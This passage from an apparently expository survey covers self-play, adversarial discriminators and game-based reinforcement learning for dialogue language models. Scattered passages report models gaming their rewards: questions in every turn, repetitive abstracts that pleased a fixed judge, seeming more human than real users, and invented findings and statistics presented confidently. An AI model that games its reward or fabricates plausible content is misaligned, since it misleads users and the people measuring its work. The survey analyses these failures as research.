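The sum runs over a hand-written list of eight dull sentences s, such as "I have no idea", and Nₛ is the number of words in each. The less likely these sentences are to follow a, the higher the score. Another formula rewards new information:

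r₂ = −log cos(h, h′).

Here h and h′ are the network's numerical representations of the speaker's previous turn and of the new reply. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, so a speaker who repeats the last turn earns 0, while a cosine of 0.5 earns 0.69. The remaining formula rewards coherence:

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) · log p(a | c) + (1/N_q) · log p_back(q | a).

Its first part is high when the reply, a, is likely given the last two turns, c. The second part comes from a network that predicts the previous message, q, from the reply. "I don't know" scores badly on this second part because it could answer any message.

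The reward for a reply was 0.25·r₁ + 0.25·r₂ + 0.5·r₃. Training used the sum of these rewards over the simulated conversation, so the credit given to a reply could also depend on the replies that followed. The conversations were two turns long at first and five at most.

Conversations between copies averaged 2.68 turns with imitation alone, 3.40 for a version that aimed only at coherence, and 4.48 after training on all three scores. However, a conversation counted as finished when one side gave a stock dull reply or repeated more than 80% of its last turn. These are nearly the same faults that r₁ and r₂ penalise, so the extra length mainly confirms that training raised the reward.

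Human raters provided more independent evidence. They compared the self-play version with the one that aimed only at coherence.

| What the raters compared | Preferred self-play | Preferred coherence only | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, overall quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversations, overall quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

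Self-play hardly changed the quality of single replies but greatly improved whole conversations. However, the raters only read conversations between two copies of the network, and nobody talked to it. The experiment therefore could not have revealed the problem seen in the negotiating agents of 2017, which did better against a simulated partner but worse against people.

Part of the improvement was that the self-play version tended to prompt the other speaker to reply. When someone asked its age, the coherence-only version answered "I'm 16", and the self-play version added "why are you asking?" The self-play version still fell into longer loops. In one conversation, two copies kept asking each other's name and age, which r₂ didn't detect because it compares only a speaker's consecutive turns. Li and colleagues admitted that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation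 good, and thought the reward should ideally come from people.

### Scores from the user's reactions

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, drew rewards from people's reactions. They recorded 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 bots, and trained new bots on this fixed record rather than by self-play. A reply received a higher reward if the user's response sounded happy, contained laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha") or had many words. Longer conversations also raised the reward, a crude early version of the engagement scores that companies later measured on live users. The bot was also rewarded for staying close in meaning to the user's message and for asking questions, with half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

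A bot trained only on the sum of these scores asked a question in every turn and made each message as long as the program allowed. It produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?" Jaques and colleagues then added a penalty for departing from the original language model, similar to the one developers use when training chatbots on human feedback. Average quality ratings rose from 1.9 to between 2.3 and 2.6 on a seven-point scale, and the bots became polite and cheerful. They drew better reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no higher.

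With the penalty in place, even crude scores had some value. Jaques and colleagues trained eight bots on one score each, and the bot rewarded only for asking questions had the second-highest ratings, behind the one trained on users' sentiment. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), which also used hand-written scores, people gave their highest ratings to a question-asking bot. Questions are part of good conversation, but rewarding them alone works poorly when nothing else keeps the bot's language natural.

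*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) revived self-play as a way to test bots. The researchers had each bot talk to itself 100 times, for ten turns each. They scored these conversations with a weighted sum of measures of sentiment, coherence and engagement, using the weights that best predicted people's ratings of the other bots. The scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the quality ratings people gave after chatting with the bots, while earlier automatic measures had stayed below 0.5. But the comparison covered only 12 bots, so a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

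Ghandeharioun and colleagues advised against training a bot directly on this score while it talks to itself, because a bot that writes both sides of the conversation could earn points for cheering up its partner by writing the partner's cheerful replies. They recommended either using a different bot or a fixed copy as the partner, or adding a second network to check whether the conversation looks real.

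### Passing for human as the winning condition

A second network can supply the whole reward. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed to test a machine by whether a judge could tell its replies from a person's. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) turned this test into a contest between two networks. A generator writes replies, and a discriminator estimates the probability D that a person wrote them. The discriminator needs no human ratings to learn from, because the source of each reply is a known fact, like the winner of a game of Go.

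The generator's reward is D. As in the 2017 negotiation training, replies that score higher than expected become more likely and those that score lower become less likely. Suppose someone asks "what's your name" and the generator answers "I don't know", where a person had answered "I am John". The low score penalizes every word of the reply equally, though "I" was a good start. Li and colleagues therefore also scored unfinished replies by having the generator complete each one five times and averaging D over the results.

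Even so, training tended to collapse within a few hours. The generator learns only from the discriminator's score, never directly from the human replies. If a few unlucky updates make its replies worse, the discriminator correctly classifies nearly all of them as machine-made and gives them about the same low reward. The generator then has no signal about which changes would help, and only a tiny chance of producing a good reply at random. A Go program avoids this problem when it plays a copy of itself, because the copy is equally weak and one of the two still wins.

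The remedy was to follow each of these updates with ordinary training to imitate the human reply. Raters then preferred the new system to the coherence-based one in 62% of single replies and preferred the older one in 18%. For three-turn conversations between copies, the figures were 72% and 10%. Learning from a discriminator also improved single replies, which the hand-written formulas had barely improved.

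The system was still far from passing for human. Its replies fooled a separate discriminator 9.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for an imitation network that always chose the most likely next word. Perfect imitation would score 50%. The imitation network reached 37% when it instead picked words at random according to their probabilities, even though the resulting replies were sometimes incoherent or irrelevant, so a high score can simply reflect a weak discriminator.

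### SPIN and the ceiling of its examples

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, dropped the separate discriminator and had a language model compete with its own previous version. Their method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already learned to imitate a set of example answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model, p_t, writes its own answer y′ to every question x in the set.
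2. The program pairs y′ with the example answer y.
3. A new model p, which starts as a copy of p_t, learns to make y more likely and y′ less likely than p_t did.
4. The new model replaces p_t and writes the answers for the next round.

Step 3 minimises the average of

loss = log(1 + e^−Δ), with Δ = λ · [log(p(y|x) / p_t(y|x)) − log(p(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x))].

Before training, p equals p_t, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the new model makes the example ten times more likely and the old answer ten times less likely. Then Δ is about 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. DPO uses the same formula, but here nobody has to compare the answers, because the example always counts as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected.

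Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 70% of the examples give A. If the model gives A half the time, 35% of the pairs have A as the example and B as the model's answer, and 15% have the reverse. Training therefore pushes the model towards A. Once the model also gives A 70% of the time, each of these two kinds of pair makes up 21% of the total, and their effects cancel.

In general, when p_t matches the examples, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so Δ averages 0 whatever the new model does. The loss curve is convex (it bends upwards), so the average loss can't be lower than its value at Δ = 0. The model already has that loss without changing, so learning stops. If A is a popular mistake, the model ends up making it as often as it appears in the examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed human examples cap the method's performance. In Go, by contrast,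 a program that beats its previous version can keep improving after it has passed every human player.

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 questions. Its average on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four rounds. Further training by plain imitation on the same collection of examples lowered the original average to 57.23, and DPO on about 62,000 pairs graded by GPT-4 reached 61.31. Nearly four fifths of SPIN's gain came from two tests, one of school mathematics and one of common falsehoods. The shrinking gains fit a ceiling, but they also lowered the learning rate for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one, so some of the slowdown was deliberate.

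The experiment is weaker evidence about dialogue. The training used only the first exchange of each conversation, and the supposedly human answers came from UltraChat, a dataset generated with OpenAI's models, so the model could at best learn to match another chatbot. The model could also copy the manner of an example without its substance. One prompt was about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compared with that of nearby towns. In the example answer, the chatbot wrote that it had no current data and recommended official statistics. After three rounds, the model first wrote that it had no recent data, then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place from a supposed 2019 report.

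### Learned judges in 2025 and 2026

Separate discriminators came back in 2025, now with language models in both roles. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced GAD, in which a discriminator learns to tell a small model's answers from a stronger model's, and the discriminator's score is the small model's reward. The old instability remains. *SODA* (2026) points out that GAD needs a period of plain imitation before adversarial training can begin. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the small model's old answers in the discriminator's training to make the reward steadier.

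A discriminator might learn to recognise length, layout and favourite words, and the generator might learn only to imitate them. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, using problems with checkable answers but leaving the check out of training. Their discriminator received only the final answers, without the reasoning, and estimated the probability that each came from the reference set. This probability was the generator's only reward. The table gives the share of new problems solved after three kinds of training.

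| Task | Imitation of reference answers | Reward for correct answers | Reward from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Working out chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

Training with the judge's reward worked at least as well as training with a reward for correctness in all three tasks, though it took longer and sometimes needed a judge much larger than the generator. It could teach multiplication where imitation failed because the generator could try its own reasoning and keep whatever led to convincing answers. The reference answers still limited how well the generator could do, but they were all correct, so matching them meant solving the problem.

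Fooling the discriminator doesn't always bring such gains. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in which the reward rises, or the discriminator's accuracy falls towards chance, without a lasting increase in correct answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) therefore keeps the correctness check, which open-ended conversation lacks, and uses a discriminator only to reward closeness to human demonstrations.

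The judge also has to keep learning. When Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of biomedical papers against a fixed judge, 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The judge tended to accept abstracts on that subject, so nothing in the training pushed the model to write about others. When the judge trained alongside the model, the model wrote varied abstracts in the right field.

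Passing for human makes most sense as a goal when the model's job is to play a human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained simulated users this way. A judge model compares the simulated message with what the real user wrote and gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulated one looks far more human. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

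Scores above 5 earn nothing extra, because in early trials the model learned to seem more human to the judge than the real person did. In a later test, 360 people picked the simulated message over the real one 57% of the time in chat and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. Such a model could be a more realistic partner for training an assistant, but training would still need a separate way to judge whether the assistant had helped.

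### Human-sounding and still useless

Sounding human is a poor measure of an assistant's usefulness. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion chatbot of the same name that was rewarded partly for replies that a classifier labelled as human. The developers report that when the classifier learned from messages without their context, it picked up on style, and the chatbot produced human-sounding replies that didn't make sense in the conversation. They added examples with mismatched contexts so that the classification also depended on whether a reply fitted its context.

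A reply can fit its context and still be worthless. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract beside a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. After training, the abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. But the model had only the title to work from, so it had to invent those findings.

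The same can happen in a chat. Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves, and the chatbot gives the wrong time in a warm, natural way. They talk for twenty turns, the user laughs and says thank you, and a reader of the transcript takes the chatbot for a person. The conversation would score well on length, sentiment, laughter and human likeness, even though the wrong answer would make the user miss the train.

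## Word games and board games with a rule-decided winner

A chatbot can please a judge by sounding right, but it can't win at tic-tac-toe that way, because a program checks the board. Since 2024 several groups have trained language models on games whose rules decide the winner. Most want to improve the model's general reasoning rather than its play. They hope that learning to plan, deduce and anticipate an opponent will carry over to other tasks, so they test the trained model on mathematics, logic and, more rarely, the skills that a conversation needs.

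### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used a word game in which an attacker knows a secret word and a defender does not. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it, and wins if the defender says it without realising. The defender wins by announcing "I know the word!" and naming it correctly, but loses if the guess is wrong. If neither side wins within five turns, the game is a tie.

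Suppose the word is "umbrella" and the attacker asks what people carry when it rains. The defender loses by answering the question, but can win by working out why the attacker is asking and naming the word. A program decides the result by searching the text for the word.

The two open models, Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, could not reliably follow these rules. Cheng and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 play itself with about 30,000 secret words and trained the models to imitate the winners' turns. They then began self-play, which they called SPAG. For each of the most common English words, one copy of the model attacked and another defended. The model learned from the winner's turns, whether the winner was the attacker or the defender, so it practised both roles. They left out the losers' turns because learning from them made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. To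 protect that ability further, they mixed in 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers written by GPT-3.

The table gives the average score on eight tests, most of them multiple-choice tests of reasoning.

| Stage | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Baichuan 2 (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| After imitation and ordinary instructions | 51.20 | 55.80 |
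| After three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The self-play rounds included the ordinary instructions, so the fair comparison is with the row above. By that comparison, self-play accounts for about two fifths of the total gain in both models, or roughly one point. Not every game with a rule-decided winner improved the model. Llama 2 also played Twenty Questions and a city-guessing game against itself, and both times it ended below its score before this training, at 47.79 and 48.78. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the city game covers too few topics.

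One of the eight tests, MuTual, has questions about multi-turn dialogues. With self-play, Llama 2's score rose from 54.18 to 55.30, but Baichuan 2's fell from 58.01 to 57.79. A Baichuan 2 trained only on ordinary instructions scored 58.35. The models won more often against GPT-4 with each round, and both sides learned to win with less talk. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model could learn to bluff or cheat in such a game, but they did not check whether theirs had.

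### SPIRAL and the advantage of moving first

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) left out both the imitation stage and the ordinary instructions. Its models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, writing out their reasoning before each move. The same model played both sides, with a prompt specifying which player it was. It received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which was credited to everything it had written as that player.

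This reward is unfair to whoever has the worse seat. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results for each game and seat, called a baseline, and subtracts it:

b ← α·b + (1 − α)·R, and credit = R − b,

where R is the latest result and α sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the player who moves first wins 60% of games and loses the rest. That seat's expected result is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so a win counts as +0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The other seat expects −0.2, so a win there counts as +1.2 and a loss as only −0.8.

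Without the baseline, 100 such games would give text written in the first seat a total credit of 60 − 40 = +20, and text written in the second seat −20. Training would make whatever the model wrote when moving first more likely, good or bad, and whatever it wrote when moving second less likely. With the baseline, the first seat's total is 60 × 0.8 − 40 × 1.2 = 0, and only the difference between winning and losing play remains. Subtracting a single average for both seats would change nothing, because in a zero-sum game that average is always 0.

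Each of SPIRAL's training steps used only 128 samples, so the unwanted pushes added noise instead of canceling out as they would over an unlimited number of games. When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and it answered with only a move, such as "bet". It ended at about 40% on general reasoning tests, compared with 47% for the model trained with baselines.

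Liu and colleagues compared training by self-play with training to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows the average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker 8B, base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
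| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation in every comparison, and the model saw no mathematics problems during training. GPT-4.1 identified recurring patterns in the model's writing. The model worked through problems case by case in 72% of late games and 71% of mathematics solutions, but it calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions.

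Only base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, made large gains. The two models with further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The base models therefore probably improved partly by learning to reason at length and answer in the required form, which developers usually teach in other ways. The game results also suggest this. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its matches across six games, and the model trained on three of those games won 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model with no training on these games won 57.6%.

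The choice of opponent also affected how much the model learned. When it trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play. In self-play, it won only about half its games against a slightly older copy throughout training, because the copy improved as well. Go programs get the same rising difficulty from playing themselves, and this seems to carry over to language models as long as the rules decide who won.

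### Adding cooperation and a judge

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker but replaced the negotiation game with a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players earn a point for every card played correctly. MARSHAL adapts GRPO to multi-turn games. For each turn, it adds up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of such sums for the same game and seat. A turn therefore gets no credit for rewards earned before it.

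Yuan and colleagues found that separate averages for each seat matter only when the seats have different prospects. Without separate averages, the normalised score of the model trained on Kuhn poker fell from about 63 to about 29 in a harder poker game. The model trained on Hanabi, where both players share the reward, dropped only from 55.6 to 52.5 in Hanabi itself. They also confirmed the danger of training against a fixed opponent. A model trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert still played that game fairly well but scored 0 in all five other games.

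The most interesting results for dialogue come from tests in which several language models answer a question together. The table gives the average over seven tests of mathematics and knowledge. In debate, one model argues against another's answer, while in AutoGen, a system for teams of models, the models cooperate.

| Model | Working alone | In a debate | In an AutoGen team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained on games | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
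| Trained with SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Trained with MARSHAL | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

MARSHAL did slightly worse than SPIRAL when a model worked alone but better when models worked together, so its games may have taught the models something about interaction as well as reasoning. In an analysis of failed debates on science questions, the trained models ignored each other's arguments or went off task less often. The two methods differ by only two or three points, though, and some of the tests are short. The tests also used language models as partners rather than people, and Yuan and colleagues measured cooperation in Hanabi by pairing the model with a copy of itself. Earlier Hanabi programs did well on that measure but badly with people.

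A win gives no information about whether the winner reasoned in a way that is useful outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to supply it by bringing back a judge model. They kept SPIRAL's three games and its credit for winning, A, and had GPT-4 read a sample of the games. The new credit is

A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for general reasoning ("enumerate the cases and compare expected values") than for rules of thumb about cards. The other score, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning deepens over the game and adapts to the opponent.

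If GPT-4 gives full marks for both, the earlier win worth +0.8 counts as 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. If φ and ψ are both 0, the win counts as 0, and so does a loss worth −1.2. A loss after perfectly general reasoning that doesn't deepen keeps its full penalty. The multiplier therefore makes the model learn more from games that contain general reasoning, whether it won or lost, and only ψ directly rewards a style of reasoning.

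Starting from the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, Stratagem scored 76% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, 5 points above Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL. On the AMC 2023 competition it scored 60%, compared with 45% for that run and 50% for the untrained model. It also scored 10 points higher than the untrained model in programming. However, Liu and colleagues had reported 78.2% and 61.6% for SPIRAL on the same two mathematics tests with the same starting model. The two groups may have set up the tests differently, but Stratagem's advantage depends on an unusually weak run of SPIRAL. Five experts who read 50 games found Stratagem's reasoning more general and better developed, so there is clearer evidence that the judge changed the model's style than that it improved results.

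### Games that a model writes and checks

All these methods use a handful of games that people wrote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, had language models write more of them, in four steps:

1. A designer model writes the rules of a two-player zero-sum game in ordinary language.
2. An engineer model writes code for the legal moves and the winning condition. It can't change the code that assigns rewards and hides each player's private information.
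3. A program replays the game many times to check that it ends, that its rewards are zero-sum, and that hidden information stays hidden.
4. A model from a different family writes its own version from the rules alone. If the two versions ever disagree about who won, the program rejects the game.

The last step matters because code can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. Models also write their own training tasks in R-Zero and Language Self-Play, but here the game's code determines the reward. GameSmith produced 26 new games. Adding SPIRAL's three games and varying the rules, board sizes and notation brought the collection to 336 variants.

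With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, too few for SPIRAL's running averages. GameSmith's baseline therefore combines two estimates:

b = (K·y + 4·m) / (K + 4).

Here y is the average result of the K other recent plays of the same game from the same seat, and m is a prediction from the game's rules and size, fitted to results across the whole collection. If the model plays a variant five times, each play has four others to compare with, so y and m get equal weight. If the other four average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3. The method also subtracts a rough estimate of how good the current position is, so a player gets less credit for a move from an already winning position.

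The model was first trained to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, including the written reasoning, and then played against copies of itself. As a control, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B solve ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, and trained the same models on an equal amount of the resulting text. The table shows the average score on 13 tests.

| Starting model | Before | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, GameSmith games | Games, then self-play |
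|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 19.4 points, of which 17.0 (88%) came from imitating a larger model whose developers had already trained it to reason, and 2.4 from its own self-play. Little of the gain from imitation depended on games, since imitating the same teacher on ordinary problems gave 15.3 points, only 1.7 fewer. Imitating that teacher on SPIRAL's three games, with the same amount of text, led to a score of 60.6, slightly lower than with ordinary problems.

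Another control removed the teacher's reasoning and left only the moves. The model then scored 28.8, far below where it had started. It had learned from the written reasoning, and the games were mainly a way to get the teacher to produce it. Training on about 1,000 transcripts gave a score of 62.3, nearly as high as training on the 8,208 used in the main comparison.

There is still a good argument for games, which need no answer key. Li and colleagues built the ordinary problem set from eight collections with known answers and kept only the solutions that matched. The game-trained model scored 45.7 on mathematics, against 40.6 for the model trained on ordinary problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. This is perhaps because many of the new games involve arithmetic. Increasing the variety from 4 families of games to 23, with the number of transcripts fixed,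 also raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. However, Mistral Nemo learned much more from ordinary problems than from games.

Self-play's small share of the gain also depends on the order of training. In SPIRAL, self-play without any imitation raised the same 4-billion-parameter model's scores more than imitation did. If both mainly teach a base model to reason before it answers, whichever comes first will produce most of the gain. The 2.4 points therefore measure only what self-play added after imitation. They also depend on the new baseline, since self-play on the same games added only 0.2 points with SPIRAL's baseline.

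### Dialogue games and the skills they leave out

GameSmith's 13 tests cover mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects, and SPIRAL and Stratagem use similar tests. None of these studies tested whether people would find the model better to talk to. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) came closer, in both the games it used and what it measured afterwards.

Playpen is a collection of games played mainly through conversation. In its version of Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and both succeed if the other guesses it. A program passes messages between the players, checks that they follow the rules and scores the result. A model's overall score is the percentage of games it finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games and divided by 100.

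Horst and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on seven games and tested it on new rounds of those games and on games it had not trained on. They compared imitation of other models' successful games, DPO on pairs of better and worse turns, and GRPO, in which the model played each game eight times with itself. The table also shows the model's results on general questions, following precise instructions (IFEval), and social and emotional understanding.

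| Training | Trained games | Other games | General questions | Instructions | Social and emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 | 57.2 |
| Imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 | 59.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 | 57.5 |

Imitation doubled the score on the trained games but made the model worse at other games, general questions and following instructions. GRPO raised the score on the trained games by less, but it also improved the model at other games and did almost no damage elsewhere. About two thirds of the gain on other games came from finishing more of them within the rules, and the rest from playing better. Self-play taught GPT-3.5 a similar skill in Deal or No Deal. Keeping to the rules is useful for an assistant, but GRPO did not improve the instruction-following score, and it raised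 the score for social and emotional understanding by only 0.3 points.

Horst and colleagues argue that these games also encourage normal language, because players must understand each other to succeed. But a model playing with a copy of itself could still drift away from normal language, as earlier agents did, and Playpen's evaluation included no games with people that could have revealed this.

Skill at one game also doesn't transfer to others in any obvious way. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, trained separate models to imitate 15 roles from nine of these games and tested each model on every role. Training on spatial games, such as exploring rooms or describing a grid, transferred best, even to word games. Sometimes training on one game improved play at a second, while training on the second worsened play at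 the first. In a few cases, a model played a role better after training on a different role than after training on that role itself. Each test used only about 20 games, so results for individual pairings may be due to chance, but the study gives little reason to expect that any word game will improve conversation in general.

In 2026 the Playpen researchers ran a public competition, the LM Playschool Challenge, whose final test used hidden games. The official results, reported in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026), are discouraging about transfer to unfamiliar kinds of game. Seven of the 11 submissions did worse on these games than the untrained models they started from. The four that improved all started from the smallest model, Alibaba's 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which had scored only 3.7. The best of them reached 15.6, still below the 18.0 of the untrained 4-billion-parameter version.

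Two of those four entries show what the model was learning. In *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, Huq and Madhyastha (2026) first trained the model to imitate complete successful games. In their development tests, this raised the share of games it finished within the rules from 29% to 86%. They then split the games into single turns and trained it to produce the right next move, which raised its score for quality of play from 53 to 64 but did not increase the share of games finished within the rules. In the official test, their final model gained 32.9 points on hidden rounds of familiar games and 6.5 on unfamiliar games. It lost 1.9 points on ordinary language tests.

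Li also started with imitation, then looked at the remaining errors. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the model kept repeating guesses that the game had just ruled out. Li paired valid guesses with faulty ones made at the same point in a game and trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which stopped the repeated guesses. An earlier attempt to compare whole dialogues scored 12.4, below the untrained model's 13.1, because the model began adding conversational introductions that broke the games' rules. Comparing whole dialogues makes it hard to tell which turns deserve credit for the result, a problem that comparing single turns largely avoids.

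Neither entry used GRPO or a similar method, so the competition did not settle whether the balanced results of 2025 would hold up. It did show how an average can hide damage to conversational skills. Li's final model averaged 44.1 on the ordinary language tests, against 44.2 for the untrained model, but only because a large gain on reasoning puzzles offset losses elsewhere. Its instruction-following score fell from 68.5 to 51.9, and its score on a test of emotional understanding fell from 64.8 to 56.4.

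## Hidden-role games such as Werewolf

Players win hidden-role games by talking, which tic-tac-toe and poker barely require. Everyone knows something that others don't, some players have a reason to lie, and the group votes on whom to believe. This is much closer to ordinary conversation, which also involves persuasion and guessing about other people. The rules still determine who wins, so no judge model is needed to decide the result.

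In Werewolves, a six-player version of the party game Werewolf, two werewolves who know each other's roles play against four villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose a victim, and a villager called the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf. Another villager, the Witch, can save a victim once and poison a player once. Each day, every living player speaks once, then everyone votes, and the player with the most votes is eliminated. The villagers win when no werewolves are left, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

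Small models play Werewolf badly without training. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models compete in 22 social games, six of them with hidden roles. When playing as a villager, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its daytime votes for a werewolf. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so with 16% of its votes, well below the 43% expected from random voting.

Stronger models often revealed secrets. In Chameleon, four citizens know a secret word and the chameleon doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, and a chameleon who is caught can still win by naming the word. GPT-5-mini never gave the word away in its clue, but it revealed the word in 70% of the discussions that followed. In one game, a citizen explained that "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout" all pointed to rugby, in a message the chameleon could read. Caught chameleons guessed the word in 63% of games, compared with 15%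 when nobody had named it. The prompt had not warned the citizens that the chameleon would read their messages, which may explain some of these leaks.

### Training on wins and losses

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether winning and losing are enough to teach such play. They trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolves and two word games. In Undercover, four players share a word and two have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". In Insider, players ask yes/no questions to find a word that one of them secretly knows, then try to identify that player.

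The held-out test used Chameleon, Spyfall and Resistance. In Spyfall, a spy doesn't know the group's location and tries to hide this from the other players. In Resistance, the group votes to approve the team for each mission, and two spies secretly sabotage the missions.

The model first learned to imitate turns from won games, then trained with GRPO on wins and losses. Its opponent was Google's Gemma-3-27B, which is almost seven times its size. The table gives the model's win rate against Gemma.

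| Stage | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with the best prompting method | 42% | 43% |
| After imitating won games | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 steps of GRPO | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 steps of GRPO | 86% | 45% |

The best prompting method gave the model a strategy guide that GPT-5 had written for each game. Imitation improved play only in the games used for training, while GRPO also improved play in other games, much as in Playpen. No person rated a conversation or supplied an example game. The method also worked for models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

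The 54% probably overstates typical performance on unfamiliar games. He and colleagues repeated the training ten times with half as many games per step. After 180 steps, these runs averaged 75% on the trained games and 45% on the held-out ones, with a best held-out score of 49%. The researchers also chose the 180-step version of the main run because it did best on the held-out games, so its score may be partly luck. By step 240, the main run had fallen to 44.7%, close to the ten runs' average of 45.8%. A gain of about 6 points over imitation is a safer estimate than 15, though the ten runs may have scored lower because they trained on fewer games.

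The decline after step 180 was concentrated in two hidden roles. In 60 test games per role, the model's wins fell from 52 to 27 as a Resistance spy and from 58 to 40 as the chameleon. Those 43 lost wins exceed the net loss of about 35 across all the held-out games, so results in the other roles improved slightly. The spies sabotaged 60% of their missions, down from 98%. In one game, the caught chameleon correctly guessed "rabbit" at step 180. At step 240 it said that it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed "moo", its own clue. The model was still getting better at the trained games, so the decline did not show in those results.

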